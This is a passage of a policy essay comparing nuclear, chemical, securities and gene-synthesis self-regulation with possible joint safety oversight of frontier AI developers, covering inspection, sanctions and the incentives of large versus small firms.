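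Plants became much safer and more productive. In the 1980s a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum annual output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 it produced about 91% and usually had no automatic shutdowns, and workers' exposure to radiation had fallen by a factor of six, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. These figures come from INPO's own chief executive, and they don't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO rather than to new federal rules or ordinary experience. Every American operator belonged to INPO, so there was no comparison group.

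Critics question both INPO's impartiality and the NRC's enforcement. The Union of Concerned Scientists has asked whether an inspector can be impartial when the industry pays for it. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, by the government watchdog POGO, found that the NRC had left some high-priority safety problems open for nearly 20 years. If the NRC was that slow, either peer pressure must have improved safety more than the threat of a federal order did, or some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

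### Chemical companies without sanctions

The American chemical industry was already old when it adopted common safety rules. Its main association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, dates from 1872. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. Nash found that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or the government considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

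In October 1989 the association made a program called Responsible Care a condition of membership. It had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 practices, on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The codes didn't say how much a company must cut its pollution. In the 1990s each company set its own targets, graded its own progress once a year and sent in the results, signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a member but had never done so for breaking the codes.

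King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987, whether or not their owners belong to the association. King and Lenox used ten years of these reports from 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. In 1990, 130 of the companies took part in the program, and in 1996, 160 did.

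A pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then estimated what each facility would be expected to emit given its size and its part of the industry:

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions,

measured on a standardized scale. A company improved if this figure fell from one year to the next. The analysis also allowed for its size, its fame, how far it specialized in chemicals and how dirty it had been to begin with.

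Members started out dirtier than comparable companies, and after 1990 they improved more slowly. The difference was 0.045 points a year, with a standard error of 0.014. This difference is only about a ninth of the typical variation in yearly improvement, but it is in the wrong direction for a program meant to help.

Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, followed a similar pattern. After the program began, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a chemical company could have credited Responsible Care with real progress.

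The evidence that membership made companies worse is not strong. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, the effect was still negative but no longer statistically significant. That comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it had little chance of detecting an effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at first, which would make them look dirtier. The study covered toxic emissions, not accidents or dangerous shipments. The finding that members improved no faster than non-members is much better supported than the finding that they improved more slowly.

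King and Lenox think some companies joined for protection. A badly run company could point to its membership after an accident, and outsiders who couldn't see how companies were run would find it harder to tell the well-run ones from the badly run ones. The White House Accord could protect AI developers in the same way.

The program's supporters expected informal pressure to be enough. Executives from leading companies did pressure laggards at industry meetings, according to an analysis that the National Commission cites. Executives face similar pressure in INPO's private meetings, but their grades come from outside inspectors, whereas the chemical companies graded themselves.

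In the 2000s the association began to require outside certification. This addressed the weakness that King and Lenox had identified, but their data end in 1996, so the data can't show whether certification reduced emissions. A certifier can confirm that a company has the required procedures even if its pollution hasn't fallen. Measuring the effect of certification would take a before-and-after comparison like King and Lenox's.

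### Brokers under a government supervisor

American stockbrokers have had self-regulatory organizations since 1792, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*. The stock exchanges policed their own members, but many brokers traded outside the exchanges. After the crash of 1929 and the creation of the SEC in 1934, Congress looked for a way to supervise these outside brokers too. They already had a joint arrangement in the code committees that investment bankers ran around the country in 1934. By January 1935 the bankers were discussing how to keep that structure, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Key to FINRA Documents* (2024).

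The Maloney Act (1938) let brokers form associations to write and enforce rules under SEC oversight. Each association had to give its members fair representation in making the rules and choosing the officers. An association could suspend or expel a member, and the act generally kept a firm expelled by one association out of the others. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939 and for decades was the only general association of this kind. It became part of FINRA in 2007.

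Joining the NASD was voluntary at first, but members could deal with each other at wholesale prices while outsiders paid retail. The SEC Historical Society calls this "government-sanctioned cartelization". The discount worked quite well as an incentive, since about 4,750 of 5,785 registered firms, or 82%, had joined by 1962. Congress did not make membership compulsory for nearly all firms that deal with the public until 1983. *A Practitioner's Guide for Entrance to Nasd Membership*, from 1985, describes virtually all such firms as members.

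Once membership was compulsory, an expelled firm could no longer do business with the public, a far stronger sanction than the Chemical Manufacturers Association ever had. The brokers' arrangement therefore supports the case for legislation, but it took 45 years to reach this form, and for most of that time firms belonged because membership gave them a commercial advantage.

It is hard to say how much fraud the system has prevented. Once every firm had to join, there were no comparable firms outside it to measure members against, and a stricter association may record more violations simply because it looks harder for them.

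Background oversight by a regulator isn't enough by itself. In 2004 the SEC let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The banks badly misjudged their mortgage investments, and in 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the program and called it "fundamentally flawed", as the National Commission recounts. The SEC oversaw both arrangements, but only the brokers' association had its own rules and could discipline or expel members.

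### Where AI developers differ

| Industry | Parties | Shared reputation | Ease of inspection | Gain from breaking away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene synthesis, 2009 | 5 founders, about 50 suppliers | Fairly strong | Easy with fake orders | Small |
| Nuclear power, 1979 | 26 utilities (in 2010) | Very strong | Good, at fixed sites with similar technology | Small |
| Chemicals, 1990 | 130 members, about 1,500 companies | Strong | Good for emissions, poor for practices | Moderate |
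| Brokers, 1938 | Thousands | Moderate | Fairly good, from accounts and trading records | Large for a dishonest firm |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | About a dozen | Moderate so far | Poor from outside, better with access | Possibly very large |

The entries for reputation and gain are judgments. The number of parties favors the AI companies, which have fewer chief executives to bring together than INPO does. They could all meet in private and hear each other's grades, as INPO's members do, if someone they trusted were able to grade them.

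Shared reputation is less of a help. The chief executive of GENEART said in 2009 that his industry's growth depended on "an impeccable safety record" (Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*). But a company has little reason to protect an industry in which it has only a small stake. Suppose a serious accident would cost the whole industry L in future profits, a precaution by one company lowers the chance of that accident by q, and the company's share of the industry's profits is s. Apart from its own liability, the precaution is worth

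q × s × L.

If L is $100 billion, q is half a percentage point and the leader's share is 30%, the precaution is worth $150 million to the leader and $500,000 to a start-up with a share of 0.1%. If the precaution costs $15 million, the leader will willingly pay for it but the start-up won't. This fits King and Lenox's finding that larger, better-known and more specialized chemical companies joined more often. For AI, it suggests that a shock such as the attack on Hugging Face will motivate the leaders more than the newcomers.

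Gene synthesis is the closest match to frontier AI in age and competition, and it also crosses borders, but its safety commitments cost companies less. A DNA supplier refuses a handful of unprofitable orders and sells everything else, while a frontier developer that accepts a limit on training gives up the product it hopes to lead with. The IGSC is therefore a good precedent for sharing information about attackers or checking the identity of customers who want dangerous capabilities, but a poor one for a compute cap.

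Nuclear power is an imperfect precedent because INPO's members barely competed, though INPO had real authority over them. Ellis, who used to run INPO, subtitled his talk "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?" He said that utilities served separate regions, used almost the same technology and had no secrets to protect, so an engineer from one utility could inspect another's reactor without anyone losing business. An OpenAI researcher couldn't spend two weeks inside Anthropic on the same terms, so AI inspectors would have to come from outside the competing companies, where fewer people have the necessary skills. INPO had about 250 technical employees for its 26 members, plus people on loan from the utilities.

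Oil companies resemble AI developers more closely in this respect. The National Commission thought an INPO for offshore drilling was worth having, but it expected trouble from varied technology, trade secrets and fear of antitrust claims. It also noted that the government owns the seabed and could make membership a condition of drilling there. AI developers mostly train models in private data centers, so a government would have to require membership for something else, perhaps for public contracts or for the sale of models.

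The comparison with the chemical industry may be unfair to AI developers, because a company can hide less easily among a dozen than among 1,500. But King and Lenox could expose Responsible Care's shortcomings only because a law made every factory publish its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined the program. Nothing comparable exists for AI training, so a joint program that achieved nothing might go unnoticed for longer.

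The regulator that Hassabis proposed in July 2026 is modeled on the regulation of brokers, but its inspectors would have trouble knowing what to measure. A broker's examiner compares accounts and trades with settled rules. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate issued on one day is little evidence about a system that later changes. Exclusion would also hurt an AI developer less at first, because AI developers don't need to trade with each other, while a broker outside the NASD paid more for every trade with a member.

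Frontier AI developers need chips, cloud computing, insurance and large customers. If a few big insurers or buyers insisted on membership, as AstraZeneca did with screening and the nuclear insurer did with INPO, staying out would cost a developer money from the start. A start-up with no revenue and its own chips could still ignore those insurers and buyers.
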